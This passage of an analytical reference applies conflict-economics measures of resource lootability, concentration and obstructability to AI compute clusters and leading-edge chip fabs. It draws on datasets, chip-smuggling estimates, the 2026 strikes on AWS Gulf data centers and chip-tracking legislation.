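The simplest coding is yes or no. Gilmore and colleagues built their diamond dataset, DIADATA, so that researchers can treat secondary deposits as lootable and primary ones as not. It covers 1946 to 2004 and also gives each deposit's dates of discovery and first production, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's data page, *DIADATA* (2005). The distinction between secondary and primary deposits captures most of what Ross meant by lootability, but only for diamonds, and a deposit's type and dates don't show how much it is worth or how the stones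 leave the country.

*GOLDATA* (Balestri 2013) is a similar list for gold. AidData's *Gold Deposits* (2017), a map made from it, uses 2,969 entries from 108 countries and separates deposits into lootable, surface and non-lootable.

The Global Resources Dataset, which covers far more resources, treats gold differently. In its codebook, Denly, Findley and colleagues (2021) call a resource lootable if it has high value and low barriers to extraction. Almost anyone can pan for river gold, so they count all gold as lootable, even where a site needs expensive machinery. The dataset has a separate entry for each site in each year, but all sites producing the same commodity get the same lootability score. It also records whether a site is artisanal (worked by individuals on a small scale) or industrial, which a researcher could use to correct the score.

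The entries come from United States Geological Survey reports on minerals and fuels, so the dataset has no drugs, crops or timber. Cement has the most entries, 10,043 out of 77,782. The entries for Sierra Leone and Angola begin in 2002, the year both countries' civil wars ended.

Some researchers rank resources instead. Graham (2011), in *Decisive Victories or Negotiated Settlements*, used four levels: river diamonds are highly lootable, opium and cocaine lootable, rock diamonds nonlootable, and oil and gas highly nonlootable. The order is sensible, but the reasons given for it are weaker. Graham's table lists the same inputs (labor and land) and minimal transport for both cocaine and rock diamonds, so they differ only in their markets, which are black for cocaine and traditional for rock diamonds. But rebels can sell diamonds on black markets too, and their main obstacle to mining rock diamonds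 is the machinery required.

Graham also coded resources by country, and acknowledged that this doesn't show whether rebels used them. In Colombia, a national variable gives four rebel groups the same score, even though the FARC and the ELN profited from drugs or kidnapping and the EPL and the M-19 did not.

Ross sorted resources into a grid with two levels of lootability and three of obstructability, which is reproduced in *The relationship between natural resources and armed conflict onset* (Espedal, 2012). One of the six cells is empty because Ross listed no resource that was both lootable and highly obstructable. The grid has no separate category for concentration. Espedal treats it as part of lootability because rebels should find scattered resources easier to loot, but an army may find them harder to hold.

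The Rebel Contraband Dataset records what rebels did, rather than what a resource is like. In *Funding rebellion*, Walsh, Conrad and colleagues (2018) coded whether a rebel group earned a significant part of its funding from any of 26 resources, and whether it did so by extortion, smuggling, theft or selling future rights. Each record covers one rebel group and one government in one year from 1990 to 2012. Smuggling appears in 34% of the 1,447 records, extortion in 30% and theft in 3%. A separate variable marks activities that probably earned the group more than $5 million in a year.

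Walsh and colleagues leave it to other researchers to build measures of lootability and concentration from these records. Anyone who used income alone would confuse what rebels earned with what they could have earned. The M23 rebels in eastern Congo never controlled mining areas and lived off foreign support and crime, but that doesn't make the minerals there any harder to dig. PRIO's *The Natural Resource Conflict Dataset* (2012) has a similar limit, since it codes the role a resource played in a war, such as paying for the rebellion. Walsh and colleagues' data also don't cover what governments earn from the same resources.

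### A scale with written anchors

The scale below scores each criterion as low, medium or high. Each score has an anchor, a written description of what qualifies for it. The scale is original to this reference, and no conflict dataset uses it.

Anyone using the scale has to fix three things first.

- **The taker.** A score for concentration means something different for an army and for a band of 50.
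- **The unit.** This can be a site, a country or the world. Espedal, following Lujala, notes that river diamonds can be a point resource on a local scale and a diffuse one on a global scale.
- **The period.** Nobody could block Sudan's oil exports before August 1999, because there weren't any. After South Sudan became independent in 2011, most of the oil was in one country and the pipeline to the sea ran through another.

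In the table, a site is a place up to two kilometers across from which someone can control the output, such as a mine, an oil platform or a patch of gravel. "A few people" means about a dozen people with rifles and explosives.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Half the output takes more than 20 sites | Half the output takes 2 to 20 sites | One site produces half the output or more |
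| Lootability | At least one step needs heavy equipment or engineers | Hand tools are enough, but the group has to hold land for a season or use vehicles | A few untrained people can extract, carry and sell it within weeks |
| Obstructability | A few people could stop most of the flow for less than 3 days a year | They could stop it for 3 to 30 days a year | They could stop it for more than 30 days a year |

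The hardest step in looting a resource determines its lootability score. For obstructability, the flow that can be blocked includes inputs such as electricity as well as the product. The cutoffs are arbitrary, and testing others would show how much the scores depend on them.

Here are four familiar cases, with the country as the unit and 2000 as the year. The scores are rough judgments, not measurements.

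| Resource | Concentration | Lootability | Obstructability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone's river diamonds | Low | High | Low |
| Afghan opium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Angola's offshore oil | Medium | Low | Low |
| Sudan's oil | Medium | Low | High |

Opium gets only a medium score for lootability because a grower has to hold a field from sowing to harvest. Sudan's high score for obstructability assumes that attackers could hit its pipeline repeatedly. The 1999 bombing stopped exports only briefly, but if each repair took five days, seven attacks in a year would close the pipeline for 35 days.

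These scores match Ross's grid except for opium, which he groups with river gems. Graham also ranks opium one step below river diamonds. The agreement with Ross is only a weak check, because the anchors for lootability and obstructability come from his definitions.

### Why a single total misleads

Adding up the scores for the three criteria can give two resources the same total even though no one would find them equally easy to capture. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, Sudan's oil gets 6, Sierra Leone's diamonds get 5, and Afghan opium and Angola's offshore oil get 4 each. But a small armed group can trade opium and can do almost nothing with an oil platform. The platform is easier for a government to capture because the government can tax it openly, which it can't do with opium.

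Adding the three scores into a total is misleading partly because high concentration makes a resource easier for an army to capture but harder for a small band. *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* similarly reports that Le Billon expects point or diffuse resources to favor whichever side can better capture the revenue.

Obstructability causes a different problem because it measures leverage, not income. The people who can cut Sudan's pipeline may end up with no money. Adding an obstructability score to a lootability score therefore mixes what a group could demand with what it could steal.

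Each resource gets a separate rating for each kind of taker. A government benefits most from a concentrated resource that others can't easily loot, so its rating is the concentration score, raised one step if lootability is low. A faction that seizes the government gets the same rating because it inherits the same ministries and contracts. A foreign state that occupies the area gets the concentration score with no increase, because engineers and buyers may refuse to deal with an occupier. A small group looking for income gets the lootability score, lowered one step if concentration is high.

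| Taker | Sierra Leone's diamonds | Afghan opium | Angola's offshore oil | Sudan's oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, or a faction that seizes it | Low | Low | High | High |
| Foreign state occupying the area | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Small armed group, for income | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Small armed group, for leverage | Low | Low | Low | High |

The rating for a government in Sierra Leone is too low for the years when Siaka Stevens shared the diamond income with private dealers. The profile describes what the resource makes easy, and a ruler with the right arrangements can capture more of the income than the rating implies.

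### How much depends on the anchors

If the medium anchor for lootability no longer included holding land for a season, opium's lootability rating would rise to high and its total would go from 4 to 5, the same as Sierra Leone's diamonds. In the profile, only the rating for a small group's income would change.

Moving the anchor for concentration distorts the total more. If "high" covered anything up to ten sites, both countries' oil would probably qualify. Angola's offshore oil would then total 5, the same as river diamonds that people can dig up with a shovel. In the profile, only the rating for a foreign state would change, from medium to high for both countries' oil.

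The obstructability score depends on whether attackers can return. If it counted only one attack a year and repairs took five days, Sudan's oil would fall to medium and its total would drop to 5. The oil would still give a small group more leverage than the other three resources.

So these changes affect the order within each row of the profile less than they affect the totals, although opium would tie with diamonds in the first test. The order is stable partly because the scale has only three steps. For instance, a government's rating for oil was already high, so it could not rise.

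### The list used in AI governance

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used their own criteria to argue that compute (computing power) is a better point for governments to intervene than data or algorithms. They argued that compute is detectable (a regulator can find it), excludable (a regulator can keep people from using it) and quantifiable (a regulator can count it), and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated, since only a few companies can make the chips. At the time, both an American executive order and the EU's AI Act used amounts of compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

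The list is about control by someone with authority, and a close parallel is how armed groups taxed minerals in eastern Congo. They could tax coltan at the mine because it was, in the list's terms, detectable and quantifiable, but gold was too easy to hide.

Sastry and colleagues' list leaves out much of what matters for capture. The concentration it describes is among suppliers, which doesn't show how many sites someone would have to hold. It also doesn't cover whether someone who seized the chips could keep them running, or whether a small team could carry off anything valuable. The paper was asking how to govern compute, so these omissions aren't mistakes.

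Later work has questioned how reliable the list is and whom it helps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policies built on controlling compute assume, without demonstrating, that the controls are technically feasible. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that excludability and concentration let companies as well as states use compute to gain power over others, and make compute hard to share. Whoever controls a resource that is easy to meter and withhold will tend to restrict access to it.

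### Four properties that ores mostly lack

The three criteria and the governance list both leave out some properties that matter a great deal for AI assets but very little for ores.

**Remote disablement** means that someone far away can stop an asset from working after a taker has seized it. Nobody can do this to a diamond, although the Kimberley Process can lower the price of stolen stones by making them harder to sell. If an asset can be disabled remotely, holding the building where it sits may be worth very little.

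**Copying without loss to the owner** breaks the assumption in Ross's arithmetic that capture reduces the owner's income. Capturing a mine narrows the gap between the two sides' incomes by (g + k) × R, where g is the share that the owner loses and k is the share that the taker gains. When someone copies a file, the owner still has it and may not notice, so at first g is zero and the gap shrinks by only k × R. Others can copy the file too, and competition may later reduce what it earns for every holder, including the original owner.

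**Fast obsolescence** means an asset soon loses most of its value because something better replaces it. Copper left in the ground for ten years is just as useful, so rebels who capture a mine can wait for investors or for peace. Someone who captures an asset that loses half its value every year has little time to profit from it.

**Dependence on operators and suppliers** is the degree to which an asset's earnings depend on skilled people running it and other companies supplying parts, software or electricity. An oil field needs engineers, which is why it scores low on lootability, but oil that has already been pumped needs only a buyer, and a cut diamond needs no maintenance. When an asset needs constant work and supplies, its operators and suppliers can influence whether someone who seizes it makes a profit.

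### A formula for expected gain

These properties are easier to compare as parts of one sum. A taker's expected gain is

chance of success × share of output kept × yearly value × years of use − cost

Suppose a taker has a 0.5 chance of capturing an asset that produces $10 billion of output a year. If it succeeds, it could sustain and keep 20% of that output for 2 years. Its expected gain before costs is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 billion × 2 = $2 billion.

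Compare a diamond field that produces $100 million a year. If the taker has the same chance of success but can keep 60% of the output for 10 years, the gain before cost is $300 million. The first asset produces a hundred times as much each year, but the expected gain is less than seven times as large. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Each added property affects a different part of the formula. Remote disablement lowers the share kept, or the years of use if the owner waits before acting. Dependence on operators mainly lowers the share kept. Copying can raise the chance of success, since a thief doesn't have to hold any ground, but the formula has no term for the owner's loss, so that needs a separate calculation. Obsolescence shortens the years of use. If an asset is worth $10 billion in its first year and half as much each year after that, its value over its whole life is

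$10 billion × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = $20 billion

which is the same as 2 years at full value. The 2 years in the example could therefore describe an asset that a taker keeps forever.

The chance of success, the share kept and the cost all depend on the taker, so the formula also has to be calculated separately for each one. A government that nationalizes a company may keep most of its staff, while a foreign army that seizes the company's building may keep none.

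The terms are not independent. Suppose the taker in the first example sends a larger force, which raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 but frightens away half the staff, cutting the share kept from 0.2 to 0.1. The gain before cost falls to $1.8 billion, and the larger force also costs more.

The formula subtracts the cost last because the taker pays it whether or not the attempt succeeds. Graham uses a similar formula for rebels' gains from war, but subtracts the cost before multiplying by the chance of winning. In the first example, where the cost is $500 million, that method would give a gain of $1.75 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The difference is largest when the chance of success is low, because most of the spending then goes on attempts that fail.

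The formula covers only taking. For a hold-up, the expected payment replaces the value of the output. That payment can't be more than the owner would lose from stoppages or spend to prevent them. For denial, the share kept is zero, so the formula always gives a loss. If the militants who closed the Panguna mine had wanted only income, they would have had no reason to act.

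## Compute clusters on the three criteria

Like a deep copper mine, a compute cluster stays in one place, costs billions of dollars to build and earns nothing without engineers and a great deal of electricity. But most of the money in a cluster goes into parts that someone could load onto a truck and sell, which isn't true of a mine shaft. The running cluster and its chips therefore need separate scores for lootability.

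### Where the compute is

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). With cooling and other overheads, the sites can draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, accounts for 1.246 GW of the 15.7 GW, or about 8%, and the five largest together account for 28%.

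The table applies the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, to sites, owners and countries. The shares for owners come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the shares for countries come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Unit | Largest shares | Herfindahl index | Equal units with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site (the 99 listed, by power) | Colossus 2, 8% | 0.02–0.05 | 22–45 |
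| Owner (end of 2025) | Google, about 25%; five American companies, 71% | 0.12–0.16 | 6–9 |
| Country (chips since 2022) | United States, 72%; China, about 10% | 0.53–0.54 | About 2 |

The index has a range because these figures give only the largest shares. The low end is the value if the remaining sites or owners have shares as equal as possible, and the high end is the value if those shares are as unequal as the figures allow. For owners, the high end also rests on the assumption that nobody outside the top five has more than 5%. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

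Compute is fairly spread out across sites but very concentrated by country. An army would have to hold dozens of sites to capture most of it, while the American government could reach most of it by giving orders to five companies.

The site data have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the listed sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The missing sites are probably small, since large ones attract news coverage. If so, the index for the whole world would be about 0.01 or less. China is badly under-represented. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart that uses the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then listed were Chinese, because open sources can't verify more.

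China's share also depends on whether one counts smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Excluding both, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents (one unit equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million with both included. China's government could not seize the rented computing power, because it is in other countries.

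Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Capturing a campus might therefore stop the work of a company that owns none of it.

The scale used here rates concentration by how many sites produce half the output. If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and no site missing from Epoch AI's list is bigger than the fifth-largest site on it, half of the American total would take at least 18 sites. The real number is probably well over 20, because the listed sites outside the top five average only 120 megawatts, so the United States probably scores low on concentration by site. But the minimum falls to 10 if the list covers 79% of the world's compute. Epoch AI also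 defines a site more loosely than the scale does, counting buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, while the scale allows only two kilometers.

A single campus is highly concentrated by definition, but the biggest campus doesn't stay the biggest for long. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was the first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Colossus 2 now draws about four times as much power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. At that rate, a site captured while it held the record would have one-eighth the capacity of the new record holder 21 months later, though it would still do as much work as before.

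### A running cluster and its parts

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Of that, $26 billion pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion pays for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. At those rates, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, including $32 billion for hardware that someone could in principle unplug and take away.

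Keeping the hardware running is much harder than unplugging it. Colossus 2 needs more electricity than a mid-sized city such as San Diego. Its cooling must work constantly, technicians must replace failed parts, and engineers must maintain the software that makes hundreds of thousands of chips work as one machine. A small, untrained team could do none of this, so the running cluster scores low on lootability, as an oil platform does.

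Because servers can be moved, their owner is also less exposed to slow extortion than Collier's mining company, which had sunk its money into a shaft. If a government raises taxes too far, the owner can ship the servers to another country, as long as the government lets them leave and a building with enough power is available there.

### What a chip is worth by weight

Prices on the Chinese black market suggest how much someone who took chips could sell them for. In 2025 the Financial Times found that dealers in China had sold about $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in roughly three months. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, a little over half of them B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is about $42,000 per chip. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes an order at a similar price, 2,400 H100s for $120 million,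 or $50,000 each.

Figures for the hardware's weight are harder to find. According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the company's servers are easy to track because they weigh "nearly two tons". The table assumes that he meant a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and that two tons is about 1,800 kilograms. It also assumes that a single accelerator with its heat sink weighs two kilograms.

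| Item | Resale value | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | $42,000 | 2 kg | $21,000 |
| A rack of 72 | $3 million | 1,800 kg | $1,700 |

A loose accelerator is worth almost as much by weight as rough diamonds from the Democratic Republic of the Congo ($25,000 a kilogram) and about a fifth as much as gold. A full rack is worth much less per kilogram because most of its weight is metal, cabling and cooling, but it still sells for over 3,000 times as much per kilogram as crude oil.

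The figure for one accelerator is rough. It would double if the real weight were one kilogram and halve if it were four. It is also probably too high for a bare chip, because the dealers mostly sold complete servers, and a chip is useless without one. In the 72-chip rack, Nvidia mounts the B200s in pairs as part of a larger unit, so a thief couldn't sell them individually to someone with an ordinary computer.

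Lootability is scored as if nobody guarded the resource. Without guards, a few people with hand tools could carry off chips worth millions of dollars, but they would need a van and a dealer, so the chips score medium.

A large campus would be much harder to empty. If all of Colossus 2's capacity were in B200 racks, it would fill about 8,200 of them, weighing nearly 15,000 metric tons, or more than 700 truckloads of 20 tons each. Selling that many chips would also lower their price, because Colossus 2 has more than twice the computing power that smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

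### Smuggling

AI chips clearly have a resale market. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but they have reached China anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

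Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the total. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

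Trade records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

In the biggest prosecution so far, the US Department of Justice charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, over two months in 2025. The second-largest case on Epoch AI's list is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites.

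For years Nvidia replied to such reports by saying it had no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In a written statement, he added that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

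None of these cases is looting, because the smugglers, or the companies they worked with, bought the chips. Epoch AI lists no raid on a data center. The smuggling undermined the American government's effort to keep the chips out of China, so it is better evidence of how easily people can evade an embargo than of how easily they could rob a cluster. It does show that a thief could find buyers, and that the two-ton weight Huang mentioned is not much of an obstacle to people with trucks and false paperwork.

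The market for stolen chips also depends on the US embargo. Smuggled chips sell for up to twice Nvidia's price because Chinese buyers can't legally get them from the company, though selling them inside China is not a crime. If the United States relaxed its controls, stolen chips would be just as easy to carry but worth less.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The worst known attack on data centers took place in the Persian Gulf. In early March 2026, Iran began striking Gulf states that host American bases, in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli campaign against it. Drones hit two facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and power loss, and water used to fight the fires did further damage in some places. Iran's Revolutionary Guard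 claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently, so that a customer who uses two zones can survive the loss of one. But in Bahrain, a second zone went down in April and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the damage exceeded what AWS had designed its redundancy to withstand.

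On September 15, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover any data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. It promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027.

Most customers had already moved to other AWS regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy. Amazon's cloud business as a whole seems to have suffered little. It earned $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when Bahrain was offline, and its annual rate of revenue reached a record. A company with sites all over the world can withstand losing two of its regions for a while, but those other sites don't help a customer whose only copy of its data was in Bahrain.

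These stoppages lasted far longer than the 30 days a year that the scale requires for a high obstructability score, but they don't count towards it because a state at war caused them. They were also denial rather than capture, since Iran gained no computing power or income from the data centers. The useful evidence for obstructability is AWS's slow recovery. A bombed pipeline can carry oil again within days, but AWS had not restored these sites after half a year, despite having plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry. The war itself may explain part of the delay, because few companies would install new servers where more drones might hit.

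The Gulf sites were general cloud facilities, which store data and run software for all kinds of customers. A cluster that trains AI models would probably be less likely to lose irreplaceable data, because its owner can keep copies of the training data and the partly trained model elsewhere. But its computing capacity would probably be harder to replace. A bank that needs a few hundred servers can find them in another region, while a lab that loses a gigawatt of AI chips may find nobody with a spare gigawatt to rent. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity is.

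### Smaller interruptions

A few people might be able to obstruct a cluster, because it stops working if it loses electricity, cooling or data connections. Most data centers have backup generators in case the power fails. According to Epoch AI, these can often supply a site's full peak demand, but they fall well short at some sites, increasingly including the largest AI data centers. The owners of those sites may have decided they would rather pause a training run, which can resume from its last saved copy, than buy a gigawatt's worth of generators for rare emergencies.

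However, if the hardware in Colossus 2 cost $32 billion and lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $18 million. An oil company may be able to sell its missed output later, but a cluster's owner can't store unused computing time, and the chips keep aging while idle. Stoppages therefore cost a cluster's owner more, relative to what the cluster earns, than they usually cost the owner of an oil field. In the hold-up calculation, this gives the cluster's owner a reason to spend heavily on protection before anyone makes a threat.

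A single campus probably has medium obstructability. A few people could plausibly shut it down for several days, but to keep it closed for more than a month they would have to return repeatedly to a guarded site in a country with a working police force. This score is closer to a guess than the others, because Epoch AI's database covers power, computing capacity and cost, but not how often sites fail or how long they take to restart. The score for the United States as a whole is low, since even the largest campus holds only a small share of the national total.

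### Location checks and remote disablement

Suppose an occupying army could use a captured campus for two years. If the chipmaker remotely disabled the chips after one month, the army would lose about 96% of that use. Thieves would have the same problem, because no dealer would pay $42,000 for a chip that might stop working within weeks.

Location verification is weaker because it would not stop a chip from working. It would only tell the maker or a government where the chip is, or at least that it is not where it should be. This could deter smuggling, because everyone involved wants to stay hidden. It would do little against an army that has openly occupied a data center, because the data center's owner already knows where the chips are.

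In 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one. It has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang described to the Senate as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling.

Whether chips could reliably report their location is still in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in one American bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told lawmakers in private discussions that of course the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

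The bill is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be a location signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would also qualify, and objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand.

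That version would do very little to protect most of the world's clusters from capture. It covers chips in foreign countries, while 72% of AI compute is in the United States. It also requires a way to detect diversion, which a chip could have without anyone being able to turn it off.

The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve the plan. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills was law as of December 4.

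Disablement would make a cluster harder to loot, but it would also create a new way to obstruct it. Whoever controlled the switch could threaten to use it against a lawful owner, and if an American company controlled it, the American government could in practice make the same threat. A buyer in the Gulf or in Europe might reasonably worry more about that than about an invasion.

### Ratings for each taker

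The ratings below follow the rules for the earlier profile, with two changes. First, the government's rating uses concentration by owner instead of by site. Second, an occupying army's rating for a single campus is medium. The rules would make it high, but that seems too high for something that needs so many specialists and spare parts.

| Taker | One large campus | All clusters in the United States |
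|---|---|---|
| Government, or a faction that seizes it | High | High |
| Foreign state occupying the area | Medium | Low |
| Small armed or criminal group, for income | Low | Medium |
| Small armed or criminal group, for leverage | Medium | Low |

A government can tax a cluster, take it over or demand a share of its capacity. A faction that seized power could do the same, but it might not get the income. AWS's customers in the Gulf moved their work to other countries when they had to, and customers who distrusted a new regime could try to move theirs too. An oil field's new owner can replace buyers who leave by selling to someone else at the world price, while a cloud company's new owner would have to win back customers who no longer trust it with their data.

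An occupying army might do better to take the servers home than to run them on site. It has the trucks to move them, and its engineers could set them up without hurry. This option, which doesn't exist with a copper mine, is the main reason a single campus is rated medium rather than low. If the maker could disable the chips remotely, the rating would fall to low.

The two columns differ for a small group that wants money because chips are easier to get at outside the big campuses. Chips pass through factories, warehouses, freight companies and hundreds of smaller data centers on the way to their users, and a box of them is valuable at every step. Nearly everyone who has exploited this so far has found it easier to buy the chips under a false name than to steal them.

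## Chip fabs on the three criteria

Like an offshore oil platform, a leading-edge fab can't move, costs billions of dollars and would be almost useless to a thief. But a platform can keep pumping for some time with the parts and crew on board, while a fab needs constant deliveries from suppliers in other countries, some of whom could halt production from abroad. "Leading-edge" here means the manufacturing processes used for AI accelerators, which chipmakers label 5 nanometers (nm) or less, though these labels are names for generations of technology rather than measurements.

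### Where the chips come from, and who makes the machines

TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. According to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026), the US Department of Commerce estimated in April 2024 that TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process information rather than store it. That share may have fallen since. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

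Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan. Handel Jones, who runs a market research firm, estimates this production at 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, compared with about 30,000 in Arizona. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a fab makes many chips at once. The New York Times reported his figures, which are cited here from SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026).

To make chips below 6nm, a fab also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. The table gives the Herfindahl index for each kind of concentration, with revenue shares from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

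| What the shares measure | Largest shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Place: TSMC's advanced wafers, by country | Taiwan, about 90%; United States, about 10% | 0.81–0.83 |
| Ownership: most advanced logic chips, by maker (2024) | TSMC, more than 90% | At least 0.81 |
| Ownership: contract chipmaking revenue, by company | TSMC, 72.5%; Samsung, 5.9%; SMIC, 5.4% | 0.54 |
| Suppliers: EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 1 |

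The scores for place and ownership are similar, but they measure different kinds of control. An army that occupied Taiwan would hold about nine-tenths of TSMC's advanced capacity. The remaining tenth is in Arizona, where the American government could seize it. The Dutch government has no leading-edge fabs, but it can decide who gets to build one because it controls ASML's exports.

Taiwan's share also depends on the definition of "advanced". OECD's *The chip landscape* uses a much wider category, all logic chips below 20nm. It lists 48 fabs that can make them, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month (converted to a smaller standard size) and a total of about 3.5 million. Taiwan has 1.55 million of that capacity, or 45%, and the United States has 24%. Most of the difference is in older processes that AI companies would not choose for a new accelerator.

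Within Taiwan, advanced chip production may be concentrated at a single campus. TSMC has raised its target for 3nm production to 165,000 wafers a month, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). If nearly all of that came from Fab 18, its 3nm site in Tainan, that campus would produce 50% to 59% of the company's advanced wafers. On the scale used here, half the output from one site counts as high concentration. But the 165,000 figure is a target, and 2nm production is growing at other sites, so the score could soon drop to medium.

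### How fast Arizona can change this

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in 12 facilities in Arizona. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes how slowly the investment leads to chip production. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but is aiming for volume production only in the second half of 2027. It broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, without giving a date for production.

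Forecasts of the American share of advanced chipmaking differ because they are shares of different totals. Taiwan's economy ministry expects 15% of production below 5nm to be in the United States in 2030 and 20% in 2036, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* gives about 30%, but this is the share of TSMC's own capacity at 2nm and beyond once the company has finished every fab it had announced.

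In the meantime, TSMC's Arizona fabs still depend on Taiwan. Taiwanese rules require the company's foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. Chips made in Arizona also go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects the pieces of silicon and seals them into a usable part. TSMC began early work on an Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, so someone who held the Phoenix site today would have a factory that can't finish its own chips.

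### Why nobody can loot a fab

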